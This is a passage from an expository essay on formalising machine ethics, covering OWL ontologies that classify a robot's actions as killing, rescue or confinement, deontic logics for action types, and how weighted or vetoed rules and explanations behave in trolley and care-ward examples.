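When Ms Adler sleeps through the night, the robot's action is not classified as Protect, even though the robot acted for her safety on the same information as before. Many nurses would say that it still protected her, because it removed a risk. A modeller who agrees could add a type for attempts, TryToProtect ≡ ∃forReasons.safe, or count a lower risk of falling as an effect. The second option needs an action model with probabilities.

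If the robot acts only because of thieves, its action also loses the label Protect, although Ms Adler is just as safe. Lindner's Rescue has no condition about reasons, and if Protect had none either, the action would get all three labels in that row. Which definition is better depends on the rule that uses it. A duty to prevent falls is presumably satisfied whether or not the robot acted for that reason, but praise for looking after a patient depends on the robot's reasons.

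Consent raises a different problem because a person can withdraw it after the action. The context contains the facts when the robot turns the lock. If Ms Adler agrees at ten o'clock but wants to leave at three, the record of the locking still includes her agreement and not her change of mind. The modeller would have to treat the robot's failure to unlock the door at three as an omission with its own record.

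### Causing non-death

Causing non-death differs from not causing death. The expression ∃causes.¬dead5 applies to an action that brought about or preserved the survival of the five, whereas ¬∃causes.dead5 applies to any action that didn't kill them, including an unrelated yawn. If a modeller defined Rescue as not causing death, the pull would no longer count as a rescue, because the man on the side track died. The yawn would count as one, provided the reasoner's input included the fact that it killed nobody.

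Even the correct form can misclassify actions if the effects are separate things. Suppose a programmer drops the brackets, treats every effect as an event and defines Rescue as ∃causes.¬Death, which means causing at least one thing that is not a death. Ringing a bell would then be a rescue, because it causes a sound and a sound is not a death. Firing a gun at someone would be a rescue for the same reason. Lindner's encoding avoids this result because "dead5" describes a whole outcome, so in any outcome outside dead5 the five are alive.

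But the brackets can also lead to a modelling error. A modeller might introduce a general class, Dead, with dead1 ⊑ Dead and dead5 ⊑ Dead, and then define Kill as ∃causes.Dead and Rescue as ∃causes.¬Dead. The outcome of the pull belongs to dead1 and therefore to Dead, so it can't also belong to ¬Dead. The reasoner would still classify the pull as a killing but no longer as a rescue.

It's safer to replace the negation with a named concept, Survival. If alive5 ⊑ Survival and Rescue ≡ ∃causes.Survival, then the pull counts as a rescue again, because one outcome can contain both a death and a survival. The bell no longer counts as a rescue, because a sound is not a survival.

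### When the record is silent

Under OWL's *open-world assumption*, a statement that is missing from the file may be true or false. The reasoner accepts only what holds in every situation compatible with the file. If a timetable lists no train at 9:15, passengers conclude that there isn't one, but an OWL reasoner would not draw that conclusion from the missing entry alone.

Suppose the side track is empty, and the record of the pull lists only the trolley's new direction and the survival of the five, written as ∃causes.(left ⊓ ¬dead5). A human reader would conclude that nobody died. But if the ontology defines Harmless as ∀causes.(¬dead1 ⊓ ¬dead5), the reasoner won't classify the pull as Harmless. The record doesn't rule out that this outcome includes a death on the side track, or that the pull caused another outcome not listed in the record.

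To get the Harmless label, the programmer has to add a statement that everything the action caused left everyone alive (∀causes.(¬dead1 ⊓ ¬dead5)). The planning model contains the information needed for this, because every variable has a value in each of its states. The class that *actions* generates in its trolley example has no such statement, so an ontology that relied on Harmless would need a modified program. The statement also covers only the people in the model.

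Missing information is more dangerous in the ward. Suppose nobody has recorded whether Ms Adler agreed to the locked door. Confine requires that she did not agree, which the reasoner cannot establish, so it doesn't infer Confine. A robot that avoids only the actions labelled Confine would lock her in. Under the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is missing as false, the program would infer Confine. That is the better result here, but in the trolley case the same assumption would lead the program to treat an unlisted person on the side track as absent.

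Neither assumption is safe for every fact, so it makes sense to write the definitions in such a way that missing information leads to a warning:

- Confine ≡ ∃causes.shutIn
- AgreedConfinement ≡ Confine ⊓ ∃inContext.agreed

The robot's action now gets the label Confine whenever it makes Ms Adler unable to leave. It gets the milder label, AgreedConfinement, only if there is evidence that she agreed. Even then it keeps the label Confine, because in standard description logic new information can add labels but never remove them. A rule against confinement would therefore need an exception for AgreedConfinement.

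The program should also distinguish "no" from "unknown". It can do this by asking the reasoner whether Action0 must be a Confine and whether it can't be one. If neither follows from the file, the answer is unknown. "Not inferred" in the ward table could mean either "no" or "unknown". Even in the row where Ms Adler has agreed, a reasoner using the original definition couldn't rule out Confine unless the ontology also stated that an action has only one context. Otherwise, the locking might have a second context in which she hadn't agreed.

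### Definitions that contain the verdict

A reasoner can't use the common definition of murder as wrongful killing to identify murders from an action's context, effects or reason, because nothing in these belongs to a class called Wrongful. The definition is valid OWL (Murder ≡ Kill ⊓ Wrongful), but the reasoner never classifies a killing as murder unless the modeller marks it as wrongful by hand. She then makes the same decision as the modeller who typed −1 next to "push", and the program can't help her make it.

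A definition such as Kill ⊓ ∃forReasons.dead1, which covers killing the man so that he will be dead, uses only facts. It isn't a good account of murder, because it includes some mercy killings and leaves out a robber who shoots a guard merely to get past him. Still, people who disagree about whether an action was wrong can usually agree on whether it meets this definition, so the definition is useful as an input to a verdict.

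Other words carry a less obvious moral judgement. "Neglect" suggests a failure to do what one ought to have done, and "abuse" suggests mistreatment. The definition of Confine may contain a moral judgement too. Ms Adler is confused, and if she nods when the robot asks about the door, someone has to decide whether that counts as agreement. That depends partly on the moral question of how much weight a confused person's wishes should have. Removing every such judgement from an ontology would be hard, but a modeller can at least write each one down next to the definition that contains it.

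Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025), in *ApplE*, put the verdict into the ontology openly. ApplE is an OWL ontology of applied ethics with classes for morally right, wrong and grey actions. One of its examples concerns a doctor who gives a teenager thirty tablets of the opioid OxyContin after dental surgery. The doctor means well and wants to spare the patient repeated visits, but the dose is against policy, and the patient becomes addicted. The modeller records the consequences, the intention, and the principles that the prescription upheld or violated, and gives scores to all of them. A rule then computes a total:

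total = severity × utility × duration + intention + violated principle + upheld principle

Each consequence has a severity, a utility and a duration. If the total score is below zero, the action is classified as a MorallyWrongAction. For example, using invented scores, the addiction might have a severity of 3, a utility of −1 and a duration of 3, which multiply to −9. A good intention at +1, a violated principle at −2 and an upheld principle at +1 add up to zero, so the total stays at −9 and the prescription is a MorallyWrongAction.

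The rule as printed takes one consequence at a time, so a single bad consequence is enough for the label, however many good ones there are. The pain relief, at 1 × 1 × 1, gives a total of +1 with the other scores unchanged, but it can't cancel the result for the addiction. The rule also doesn't require that the agent with the intention performed the action. In a file with several cases, a stranger's malice could lower the doctor's total. The ontology already has a relation between agents and their actions, so adding that condition would be easy.

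Aijaz and colleagues describe the classification as indicative, and it has the advantage that a user can trace it back to the scores. But most of the moral judgement is in the scores. A user who thinks good intentions matter more can change +1 to +10 and get a different verdict without changing any fact about the doctor, the drug or the patient.

### What classification costs

A reasoner will classify an example the size of the trolley case almost immediately. In the worst case, though, deciding whether one class falls under another is PSPACE-complete, even when classes use only the symbols in the first table and definitions don't refer back to themselves. Roughly, this means memory use stays manageable but the time may grow exponentially with the size of the file. The problem becomes EXPTIME-complete if the ontology may contain any statements of the form A ⊑ B. For the whole of OWL 2 DL,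 it is N2EXPTIME-complete, which is harder still. Reasoners often do far better than this on ontologies that people actually write, but that speed isn't guaranteed, so a robot that has to act within a second can't rely on it.

A restricted version of the language, OWL 2 EL, guarantees that classification takes at most polynomial time. It excludes ¬, ⊔ and ∀, so it can define Rescue as causing survival but not as causing non-death. It also cannot define Harmless, which needs ∀. A designer might therefore use OWL 2 EL for the types that a robot must check before every action, and leave the rest for a slower review afterwards.

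According to the documentation of *actions*, requesting the labels of one action is generally faster than requesting those of the whole plan, but going through many actions one by one may take much longer than requesting all the labels at once.

For a different reason, OWL can't define some types, such as confining someone for her own good. That type applies only if the person the robot shuts in is also the person it protects, and class definitions in OWL generally can't express that two such links lead to the same individual. This limitation matters only when there is more than one patient, because the robot might then shut in Mr Brandt to protect Ms Adler, which is a very different action.

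Developers usually deal with this by adding rules in SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language, which has variables. They can write a rule that an action belongs to the new type if it shuts in *x* and protects *x*. Unrestricted SWRL makes reasoning undecidable, meaning no program can answer every question in a finite time. Limiting the variables to individuals named in the file avoids this problem. The programmer would then also have to name the action as an individual, because such a rule can't be applied to a class like Action0.

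Vacura (2020), in *Modeling artificial agents’ actions in context*, warns that the number of statements could become enormous as the robot keeps making new observations and rules derive further statements from them. Vacura proposes a maintenance service that deletes old statements or moves them to an archive. For moral evaluation, archiving them seems much better than deleting them, since a promise from last year may be what makes today's action a breach of promise.

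### What other ontologies record

Vacura's own ontology, the deontic cognitive event ontology, has many of the entries that Lindner's record lacks. It links an action to its agent, time and results, and has separate classes for beliefs, desires, aversions, intentions, obligations, prohibitions and permissions. It can also represent that a car believes that a pedestrian believes the car will turn right.

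Vacura's ontology does much less to define types of action. In his main example, an autonomous car reaches a crossroads with a pedestrian standing in the road ahead. It can go straight on, turn right or stop. Going straight has a payoff of 100 because it is the shortest route, turning right has a payoff of 60, and stopping has a payoff of 40 because the delay is hard to predict. A separate "value judgment" component prohibits going straight and permits the other two. The type of the prohibited action is "goStraight". The ontology stores the collision as part of the resulting scene, but it contains no type such as Injure that the reasoner could derive from that scene. The system relies on the separate component to work out that driving on would be running someone over.

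The engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7007, a standard ontology for ethical robots, in 2021. Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, explain how it connects agents, plans, norms, explanations and violations. Its Action Rationale category gives the logical justification for an action. For example, the principle of autonomy can be the rationale when a care robot accepts an old person's refusal to take medicine. This rationale is a normative reason, so it doesn't belong in Lindner's forReasons entry.

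The standard deliberately leaves the norms to its users. In one worked example, a robot advises a rescue team during a flood and must not evacuate people into an unsafe area. The rule disables any action labelled "evac the area" whose destination is unsafe. The destination is a fact about the situation, but the modeller supplies the label. If a plan contained the command "drive the residents to the school", somebody would first have to label it as an evacuation. A definition of Evacuate, in terms of people being in danger and ending up somewhere else, could let the program classify the command automatically.

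The standard uses first-order logic for its definitions, which is more expressive than OWL. Houghtaling and colleagues point out that a programmer who wants to use an OWL reasoner therefore has to accept an approximate translation.

*Formalization of Ethical Theory* (zariuq, 2022) ran into a similar limit. This work adds ethics to SUMO, a general-purpose ontology with more than 20,000 concepts. Its example is a surgeon with one dying patient and one healthy patient who could donate an organ. The project gives a short proof for each of three moral theories. In the deontological version, the surgery happens if there is informed consent. In the virtue ethics version, the surgeon must also be practically wise. In the utilitarian version, the surgery happens exactly when utility is greater afterwards than before.

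All three proofs are about whether the surgery *happens*, not whether it is permissible. The difference matters because surgeons sometimes operate when they shouldn't. zariuq wanted to use permission, which SUMO can express, but the format for exporting problems to automatic theorem provers didn't handle such operators well. The proofs also don't establish what kind of surgery this is. A planned definition would have used the fact that healthy people have two kidneys, so taking one need not kill the donor, but there wasn't time to include it. Without such facts, the program can't tell a donation from a killing, and most people's verdict would depend on that distinction.

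While writing the first draft, zariuq concluded that the definitions would be cleaner if they started from a "choice point", where an agent has several options. Debellis's *A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology* uses this kind of structure. Universal moral grammar is the hypothesis that people have an innate moral faculty, like the innate language faculty proposed by the linguist Noam Chomsky. In the ontology, a moral choice has at least two alternatives and at most one decision, and a moral system such as utilitarianism can justify the decision.

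In a trolley example, Debellis (2018) calls the alternatives "TrolleySwervesAndHitsHiker" and "TrolleyKills5Hikers". These names don't describe the alternatives neutrally, since they use "hits" for the single hiker and "kills" for the five. The wording doesn't affect a reasoner, but it may influence a modeller who has to assign values to the alternatives. Because of the open-world assumption, an OWL reasoner also won't report an error if the modeller lists only one alternative, since it assumes that a second exists.

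The ontologies compare as follows:

| Ontology | What it records about an action | What determines the type of action | Where the moral status comes from | How its developers evaluated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner's, in *actions* | Command, context, caused effects, goal | Definitions and a reasoner | Outside the tool | Two small examples, one with conflicting outputs |
| Deontic cognitive event ontology (Vacura) | Agent, time, results; mental states and norms in separate entries | The modeller | A separate component | Syntax and consistency checks, a list of requirements, expert feedback, the crossroads case |
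| ApplE (Aijaz and colleagues) | Agent and role, consequences, intention, principles upheld or violated | The modeller, apart from right, wrong and grey | Scores and a rule | Consistency check, scan for common errors, 20 test questions, cases from three fields |
| IEEE 7007-2021 (Houghtaling and colleagues) | Agent, role, plan, situation, rationale, norms | The modeller, in the flood example | Norms that the user adds | Example uses; better validation to come from applications |
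| SUMO ethics ontology (zariuq) | In the transplant example: consent, the surgeon's virtue, utility | The modeller | A statement for each moral theory | Three illustrative proofs |
| Universal moral grammar (Debellis) | Alternatives, decision, participants, moral system | The modeller, in the trolley example | Rules for each moral system | More than 40 modelled scenarios |

Lindner's ontology is the narrowest of these, but it is the one in which a reasoner derives ordinary moral words, such as "kill" and "rescue", from facts about an action. A programmer could fill in its missing entries from the larger ontologies, taking the agent and the time from Vacura and the role from ApplE or the IEEE standard, and then write definitions like those of Kill and Confine that use these entries.

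The evaluations offer limited help in choosing between them. A syntax check confirms that a file is valid OWL, and a consistency check confirms that its statements don't contradict each other. ApplE's test questions, such as who acted and what the consequences were, mostly show that users can retrieve what the modeller put in. An ontology that classified every ringing of a bell as a rescue could pass all of these tests. Debellis's 40 scenarios cover the widest range of cases, but modelling a scenario isn't the same as predicting how people would describe it. A better test would give the reasoner records of actions that whoever wrote the definitions hadn't considered, and compare its labels with the words people choose for the same actions.

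## Reaching one verdict when the types disagree

A classifier can label the pull both Kill and Rescue, but the bystander still doesn't know whether she may pull the lever. If killing is forbidden and rescue is required, the program needs a further rule that turns these labels into an all-things-considered verdict. The main candidates give different answers:

| Rule | Verdict on the pull | What the programmer has to supply |
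|---|---|---|
| Veto: one forbidden type is enough | Impermissible | A list of forbidden types |
| Priority: a stronger rule defeats a weaker one | Depends on which rule is stronger | An order among the rules, or a way to compute one |
| Weighing: each type counts for or against | Permissible if Rescue outweighs Kill | A weight for each type |
| Outcomes only | Better than doing nothing, by 4 to −4 | A value for each outcome |

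Pushing the big man off the footbridge is also both a killing and a rescue, with the same scores of 4 and −4. A program that has only these labels and values must give the push and the pull the same verdict, whichever rule it uses. Anyone who wants different verdicts has to add something, such as a type for using a person, or the condition on harmful means in the doctrine of double effect.

### One forbidden type is enough

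A veto is the easiest rule to program. The program checks the action's labels and rejects the action as soon as it finds a forbidden one. The rule needs no numbers, and if killing is forbidden, the program rejects any action labelled as killing, however much good it would do.

The drawback is that the number of people affected never matters. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney use a trolley case with one person on each track. Their do-no-harm principle forbids pulling the lever, and would still forbid it if that saved five thousand people. They remark that more people on the track would make no difference under the principles they consider.

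Their deontological principle is also a veto, but it depends only on the value that the modeller gave the action itself, and it permits the pull. Lindner and Möllney acknowledge that in many textbooks deontology forbids the pull. They think a negative value would be justified for someone who believes that pulling the lever and causing the death are the same thing. A veto on the label Kill can be applied without deciding whether they are the same.

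A veto can also leave an agent with no permitted action, as happens at the lever if the rules forbid both Kill and Let Die. Some philosophers soften the veto with a threshold, so that killing is forbidden unless enough lives are at stake. The program still needs numbers in that case, at least to set the threshold.

### A logic for types and tokens

A rule about killing applies to a type, and the bystander has to choose a token. Bentzen connects the two in Action Type Deontic Logic, which covers one agent in one situation. A model in this logic contains a set G of acceptable tokens, which must not be empty. It also assigns to each basic type T a set V(T), the tokens in G that belong to T. (A third component records ordinary facts, such as whether it is raining, so that the logic can express "if it rains, you must use an umbrella".)

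More complicated types come from simple ones:

- V(not T) contains every token in G that isn't in V(T).
- V(T and S) contains the tokens that are in both V(T) and V(S).
- V(T or S) contains the tokens that are in V(T) or V(S), provided that neither set is empty. If either is empty, V(T or S) is empty too.

Permission and obligation then have short definitions:

- may[T] is true if at least one token in G belongs to V(T).
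- must[T] is true if every token in G belongs to V(T).

So must[T] is true exactly when may[not T] is false. Since G contains at least one token, the agent may do whatever she must do, and no type can be both required and forbidden.

Suppose the pear-eater can eat the pear peacefully, eat it while killing someone, or go for a walk. Only the peaceful meal and the walk are acceptable, so G = {meal, walk}. Then may[EatPear] is true because the meal is in G, and must[not Kill] is true because neither token in G is a killing. But may[EatPear and Kill] is false. The killer can't defend himself with may[EatPear], which requires only that some way of eating a pear is in G, because his way isn't. For the same reason, permission to eat doesn't imply permission to eat and hit the waiter, which is one of Bentzen's own examples.

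The bystander has two tokens available, pulling and waiting. If only pulling is acceptable, must[Rescue] and must[Kill] are both true. Here must[Kill] means only that every acceptable option is a killing. If only waiting is acceptable, must[not Kill] and must[not Rescue] are both true. The requirements must[Rescue] and must[not Kill] can't both be true, because she has no way to rescue without killing.

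The logic can derive what the bystander must or may do only once someone has decided which tokens belong in G, and that decision is the verdict she was looking for. Bentzen acknowledges that the logic takes G as given and leaves aside what makes an action acceptable. It also rules out moral dilemmas, since G can't be empty. Within these limits, a computer can always determine whether a formula with n basic types can be true, because it only has to consider models with up to 2ⁿ tokens.

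### Ross's paradox

Bentzen's unusual definition of "or" is a response to a puzzle that the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published in 1941. In Bentzen's extended version, it goes like this:

1. You must send the letter.
2. So you must send the letter or burn it.
3. So you may send the letter or burn it.
4. So you may send it, and you may burn it.
5. So you may burn it.

By this reasoning, any duty gives you permission to do anything. Standard deontic logic accepts the move to line 2, because "A or B" follows from A, but avoids the conclusion by rejecting the move to line 4. Bentzen thinks this rejects the wrong step, because people who are told they may have tea or coffee assume they can choose either.

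A defender of standard logic could say that line 2 is true but unhelpful, because it is less informative than line 1. Bentzen replies with a story about an employer who tells an employee that she may work through July. In August he reveals that she could have taken a holiday instead, and says he wanted to be as precise as possible. Nobody would accept this excuse. He had withheld one of her options, so "you may work or take a holiday" would have been more informative.

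In Bentzen's logic, the argument fails at line 2. If no acceptable token burns the letter, V(Burn) is empty, so V(Send or Burn) is also empty and must[Send or Burn] is false.

But the same definition causes trouble in prohibitions. Suppose some acceptable token is a killing but none is a theft. Then V(Kill or Steal) is empty, V(not (Kill or Steal)) contains all of G, and must[not (Kill or Steal)] is true. A programmer who encoded "do not kill or steal" this way would have a ban that can hold even when some killing is acceptable. Two separate bans, must[not Kill] and must[not Steal], are safer.

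Bentzen judges the logic by a list of inferences it should or shouldn't allow. The list rests on his own linguistic intuitions and on discussions with people who heard him present the work, and he notes that he hasn't tested it statistically. The logic also doesn't allow at least one inference he expects many people to accept, from "you may run or you may hide" to "you may hide".

### What the agent can knowingly do

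Many philosophers use a different logic for actions, called stit, short for "seeing to it that". *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (van Berkel, 2023) explains that in stit the future can unfold in several ways, and agents narrow down the possibilities by choosing. Roughly, an agent sees to it that something happens if her choice guarantees it, whatever else goes on. When the bystander pulls the lever, she sees to it that the five live and that the man dies.

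Stit theory originally had no action types. Bentzen quotes the American philosopher John Horty, who wrote in 2001 that the theory contained individual openings of individual windows but nothing to group them together. In 2017 Horty and Eric Pacuit added types, mainly to describe what agents can do knowingly.

Suppose the bystander can't see which way the lever is set. If it is on the right, pulling saves the five, and if it is on the left, pulling kills them. In each situation she has a choice that saves them, so ordinary stit implies she can save them. But she would have to pull in one and wait in the other, and she can't tell which she is in. On Horty and Pacuit's account, she knowingly saves the five only if the type of action she performs would save them in every situation she can't distinguish from the real one, and neither pulling nor waiting would.

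This matters for the verdict because a duty to rescue seems unfair if she can't knowingly fulfil it. Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", and van Berkel examines ten interpretations of this principle. But Horty and Pacuit's types don't resolve the conflict between Kill and Rescue, because they work like commands, such as "pull", and each token gets only one.

### Gentle murder

Another puzzle, published by James Forrester in 1984, concerns what people should do when they break a rule. It runs roughly as follows. Smith ought not to kill Jones. If Smith does kill Jones, he ought to kill him gently. Smith is going to kill Jones, so he ought to kill him gently. But killing someone gently implies killing him, and in standard deontic logic, anyone who ought to do something ought to do whatever it implies. So Smith ought to kill Jones.

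Bentzen's logic has the same problem, because must[Kill and Gentle] implies must[Kill]. Its models contain only acceptable tokens, so they cannot represent a gentle killing as less bad than a brutal one. Bentzen suggests adding the unacceptable tokens and ranking all of them.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replied to Forrester in 1985 with Davidson's idea that actions are events. Smith's killing of Jones ought to be gentle, but it doesn't follow that the killing ought to happen. A moral program could represent this by attaching the duty to the manner of the action token, but Lindner's record has no entry for manner.

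A ranking of actions solves the puzzle more generally. *Deontic Defeasible Description Logic*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Casini, Meyer and colleagues, uses such a ranking to add obligations and permissions to description logic. An action of type C ought to be of type D if all the best Cs are Ds. The best actions overall aren't killings, so Smith ought not to kill. The best killings are gentle, so if he kills, he ought to do it gently. These two rules are consistent with each other and with a third, that someone who kills has the right to defend himself in court.

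Unfortunately, the best killings are also all killings, so by this definition it is also true that if Smith kills, he ought to kill. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent, in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems* (2025), have conditions that exclude such empty duties. They work with a related family of logics, named after the Swedish philosopher Lennart Åqvist. For fact A to give someone an actual duty to do B, the following must hold:

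- B is obligatory given A.
- A is true, but could have been false.
- A could be true with B.
- A could be true without B.

Smith has a duty to be gentle but no duty to kill, because gentleness is the only one of the two that he could omit while still killing.

Ciabattoni and colleagues also distinguish deliberating about what to do from judging what someone has done. An agent who deliberates takes the settled facts for granted and asks what she ought to do now. If it is settled that Smith will kill, the only question left for deliberation is how gently to do it, but a judge can still condemn Smith for killing. If a robot's planner treated a killing by the robot as settled in advance, it would consider only how gently to carry it out. Designers should therefore make the planner treat a killing as settled only when the robot can no longer avoid it.

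### When a specific rule defeats a general one

A rule is *defeasible* if another rule can override it in some cases while the first rule still applies in others. The ban on confining Ms Adler must be defeasible for her agreement to lift it, but ordinary description logic has no defeasible rules.

In Casini and colleagues' logic, the modeller can write a general rule that actions ought not to be confinements and a more specific rule that they may be if the person confined has agreed. The program works out which rule is more specific by checking which conditions are exceptional given the general rules. It checks this through a series of queries to an ordinary reasoner, so programmers wouldn't need a new kind. In the worst case, the task is EXPTIME-complete, which is no harder than reasoning in the underlying description logic.

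The logic can also use information about what usually happens. If locking a ward door at night usually confines someone, and staff ought to report confinements, the program can conclude that staff should presumably report a particular night's locking. It withdraws this conclusion if it is given the information that the ward is empty and that locking an empty ward confines nobody.

But the ranking treats exceptions as faults. The best actions overall are not confinements, while at least one of the best actions that Ms Adler has agreed to is a confinement. Both can be true only if no action she has agreed to is among the best overall. By the definition of "ought", the robot therefore ought not to do anything she has agreed to, which is absurd. Likewise, in Casini and colleagues' own example, PhD students should not pay taxes but PhD students who work should, and it follows that PhD students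 ought not to work. A programmer can avoid the worst of this by always asking what is permitted given the full context rather than in general.

Casini and colleagues prove that their procedures are correct but report no experiments. Their logic also doesn't yet support reasoning about named individuals. This may matter less for Lindner's program because that program turns each action into a class.

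Preferring the more specific rule doesn't settle the case of the bystander at the lever, because neither killing nor rescue is a subtype of the other. A rule for actions that are both would be more specific, but deciding whether it permits them means answering the original moral question. Narrower rules also aren't always better. If a hospital lets staff confine patients while the floors are being cleaned, that permission would override the general ban on confining them simply because it is narrower. Designers who want to prevent this can rank the rules by hand.

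If the rules aren't ranked, the program has to report the conflict or choose one rule. Suppose the danger to the five makes pulling obligatory, and the man on the side track makes not pulling obligatory. Under Ciabattoni and colleagues' definition, the bystander ought to pull and ought not to pull. If both duties had the same condition, she would have neither duty. Reporting the conflict seems better for a robot, since a human supervisor can then try to resolve it.

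### Vetoes and prices in a simulated robot

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) tested ranked rules on a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells to the opposite side. A rule forbids the central cell, but a green sign permits it, and the designers ranked the permission above the ban. To get a green sign, the arm must first take the cube to a checkpoint without crossing the centre.

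The researchers compared three robots that differed in what they did with a predicted violation. One ignored it. Another treated it as a cost, equal to half the width of a cell, so it broke the rule whenever the shortcut was worth more than that. The last used a veto and discarded any action that it expected to be illegal. Each robot made 400 runs:

| Treatment of violations | Cube reached the goal | No part of the cube broke the ban on the centre |
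|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Priced | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Vetoed | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The robot complied much more under the veto than under the penalty, but it reached its goal far less often. This is partly due to the design of the test. A robot that crossed the centre illegally got a red sign, and the rules then required it to stop moving, so one violation usually ended a robot's run under the veto.

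The robot with a veto broke the rule in a third of its runs. The veto could only reject violations that the robot predicted, and the robot had to predict the cube's position from camera images. The average error was about a quarter of a cell, and the worst one per cent of errors were larger than a whole cell. With exact positions from the simulator, a robot under the same rules complied in 93% of runs. Adding a small safety margin around the cube raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7% for the robot that used camera images. This suggests that a moral program's strict ban on killing is only as reliable as the model that predicts deaths.

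The exception worked fairly well. The veto robot moved the cube to the central cell on 7.4% of the occasions when it could have but the sign forbade it, compared with 53.5% when the sign permitted it. The robot also had a rule, like the one about gentle murder, that required it to leave the centre if it was there illegally. This rule came into force 129 times for the veto robot, but on 68 of those occasions the cube wasn't in the centre.

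Waldner and colleagues also found that the results depended on what "in the cell" means. The veto robot obeyed the ban in 97.8% of runs if the phrase refers to the cube's centre when the cube is at rest, but in 65.5% of the same runs if it refers to any part of the cube at any point along its path. A programmer defining Kill or Confine has to make similar choices.

The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each action. However, the rules concern a cube on a grid, where stopping is a safe response to conflicting rules, whereas in the trolley problem a robot that stops lets the trolley kill five people.

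### Weighing duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross (not the Ross of the letter paradox) rejected fixed rankings. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argued that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, helping others and not harming them. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning that an act of that kind would be an actual duty if it weren't also an act of some other morally important kind. This closely matches the problem of an action with several labels. Ross thought that the duty not to harm people is generally stricter than the duty to help them, but he gave no formula, so people have to judge which duty is weightier in each case.

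A program needs something more definite, and the obvious method is to give each type a weight and add them up. In the ward case, suppose Confine is worth −7 and Protect +5. Suppose also that the ontology contains a broader class, PreventHarm, worth +5, and that every Protect is a PreventHarm. The reasoner then infers three labels for the locking of the door:

−7 (Confine) + 5 (Protect) + 5 (PreventHarm) = +3

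The total is positive, so the program permits the robot to lock Ms Adler in. But the lock prevented one fall, and the sum includes that benefit twice. If it counts once, the result changes:

−7 (Confine) + 5 (Protect) = −2

The program now forbids the same action, although nothing about the robot, the door or Ms Adler has changed. With these weights for the benefit, the mistake changes the verdict whenever Confine is worth between −5 and −10. Someone tidying up the ontology could cause the mistake by adding a broader class, without thinking about the ward.

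One repair is to count only the most specific labels. The program then drops PreventHarm because Protect is more specific, and the total is −2. This also handles consent well. If Ms Adler agreed and AgreedConfinement has a weight of −1, it replaces Confine and the total becomes +4. But if someone adds a subclass such as ConfineAtNight and forgets to give it a weight, it also replaces Confine, and the −7 disappears. The program should therefore keep the most specific labels that have a weight. Even then, it will count a benefit twice if two types overlap and neither is a subclass of the other, as might happen with PreventFall and PreventInjury.

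Another repair is to store only the weight each subclass adds to its parent's. PreventHarm keeps its +5, and Protect gets 0, or perhaps +1 if acting for her safety deserves extra credit. Summing the weights then works, though the modeller has to revise them whenever the hierarchy changes.

Attaching weights to the facts behind the labels is more reliable. Being shut in without having agreed counts −7 and being kept safe counts +5, however many types involve them. The program can store the facts that support each label and count each fact once. The modeller still has to notice when two facts describe the same thing, such as "Ms Adler is safe" and "Ms Adler has not fallen", but a short list of facts is easier to check than every route through an ontology.

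Weights on facts also fix the opposite mistake, which is ignoring how many people an action affects. Lindner's labels don't record that number, so if Kill is worth −5 and Rescue +5, the pull scores 0 whether it saves five people or five hundred. The planning model by Lindner and colleagues gives the survival of the five a value of 5, so a larger group could get a larger value.

Double counting can also happen when the program compares options. Suppose the robot scores locking the door at −2, which includes 5 points for preventing Ms Adler's fall, and leaving it open at −5 because she would then fall. Locking looks better by 3, the same error as before, because the fall counts both as a benefit of locking and as a harm of not locking. The programmer should count the fall only once. Comparing −2 with 0, or −7 with −5, gives the correct difference of 2 against locking. The planning model gives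 points for both survival and death, but it does so for everyone on the tracks, so this doesn't favour either option.

A programmer who thinks that only outcomes matter can do without labels, and on that view the bystander should pull the lever. Counting outcomes handles large numbers well and gives a clear answer when every option is a killing or a letting die. But it favours pushing the big man, and it cannot account for a promise or a refusal of consent unless the modeller treats these as outcomes too.

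A mixed rule seems most sensible for a care robot. It would veto a few action types outright, use ranked exceptions for matters such as consent, and assign weights to facts for the rest. The lever case remains hard under any such rule, because people who agree on all the facts still disagree about whether Kill belongs on the veto list.

### Explaining the verdict

Whichever rule a program uses, people will want to know why it reached its verdict. Lindner and Möllney extended HERA to extract reasons from the same logical formula it uses to reach a verdict. A *sufficient* reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict. A *necessary* reason is a smallest condition without which the verdict would have been different.

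The do-no-harm principle forbids the bystander from pulling the lever in the case with one person on each track. The sufficient reason is that the second person's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Each of these two facts is also a necessary reason, since the verdict would change without it. HERA can therefore explain briefly that pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the second person's death.

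A full sufficient reason can be strange. For example, one sufficient reason HERA gives for permitting the bystander to wait is that waiting doesn't cause the first person's death and the second person's survival isn't bad. To get a more natural explanation, Lindner and Möllney look for necessary reasons that form part of a sufficient one. Here, the only such reason is that waiting doesn't cause the first person's death.

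Sometimes no such reason exists. If the pull kills two people, each death alone is enough to forbid it, so neither is necessary. Likewise, if an action is both a killing and a theft, and the rules forbid both, removing one label doesn't change the verdict. The program should then report both reasons, so that nobody thinks fixing one problem would make the action permissible.

The method was also slow, taking several minutes on a desktop computer for even the small trolley case under double effect. A logically correct reason can still be the wrong thing to say. In an example Lindner and Möllney borrow from the philosopher Michael Stocker, someone visits a friend in hospital. "I came because visiting you causes no harm" would be a poor explanation, since the friend hopes the visitor came because he cares.

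An explanation can help expose the double counting in the ward, but only if it includes the right details. Suppose the program has permitted the robot to lock the door, with a total of +3. If the program treats the labels as independent when it generates the explanation, it will cite both Protect and PreventHarm, and a careful reader may notice that they are the same benefit. If it uses the fact that every Protect is a PreventHarm, Protect alone guarantees the verdict, so the explanation shrinks to "because it protects Ms Adler", which sounds reasonable and hides the mistake. A program that uses weights should therefore show the sum and the fact behind each number. Waldner and colleagues' robot keeps a similar log for its rules, recording which rule applied, on what facts and with what result. From this log, they could tell how often the robot had wrongly believed that the cube was in the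 forbidden cell.

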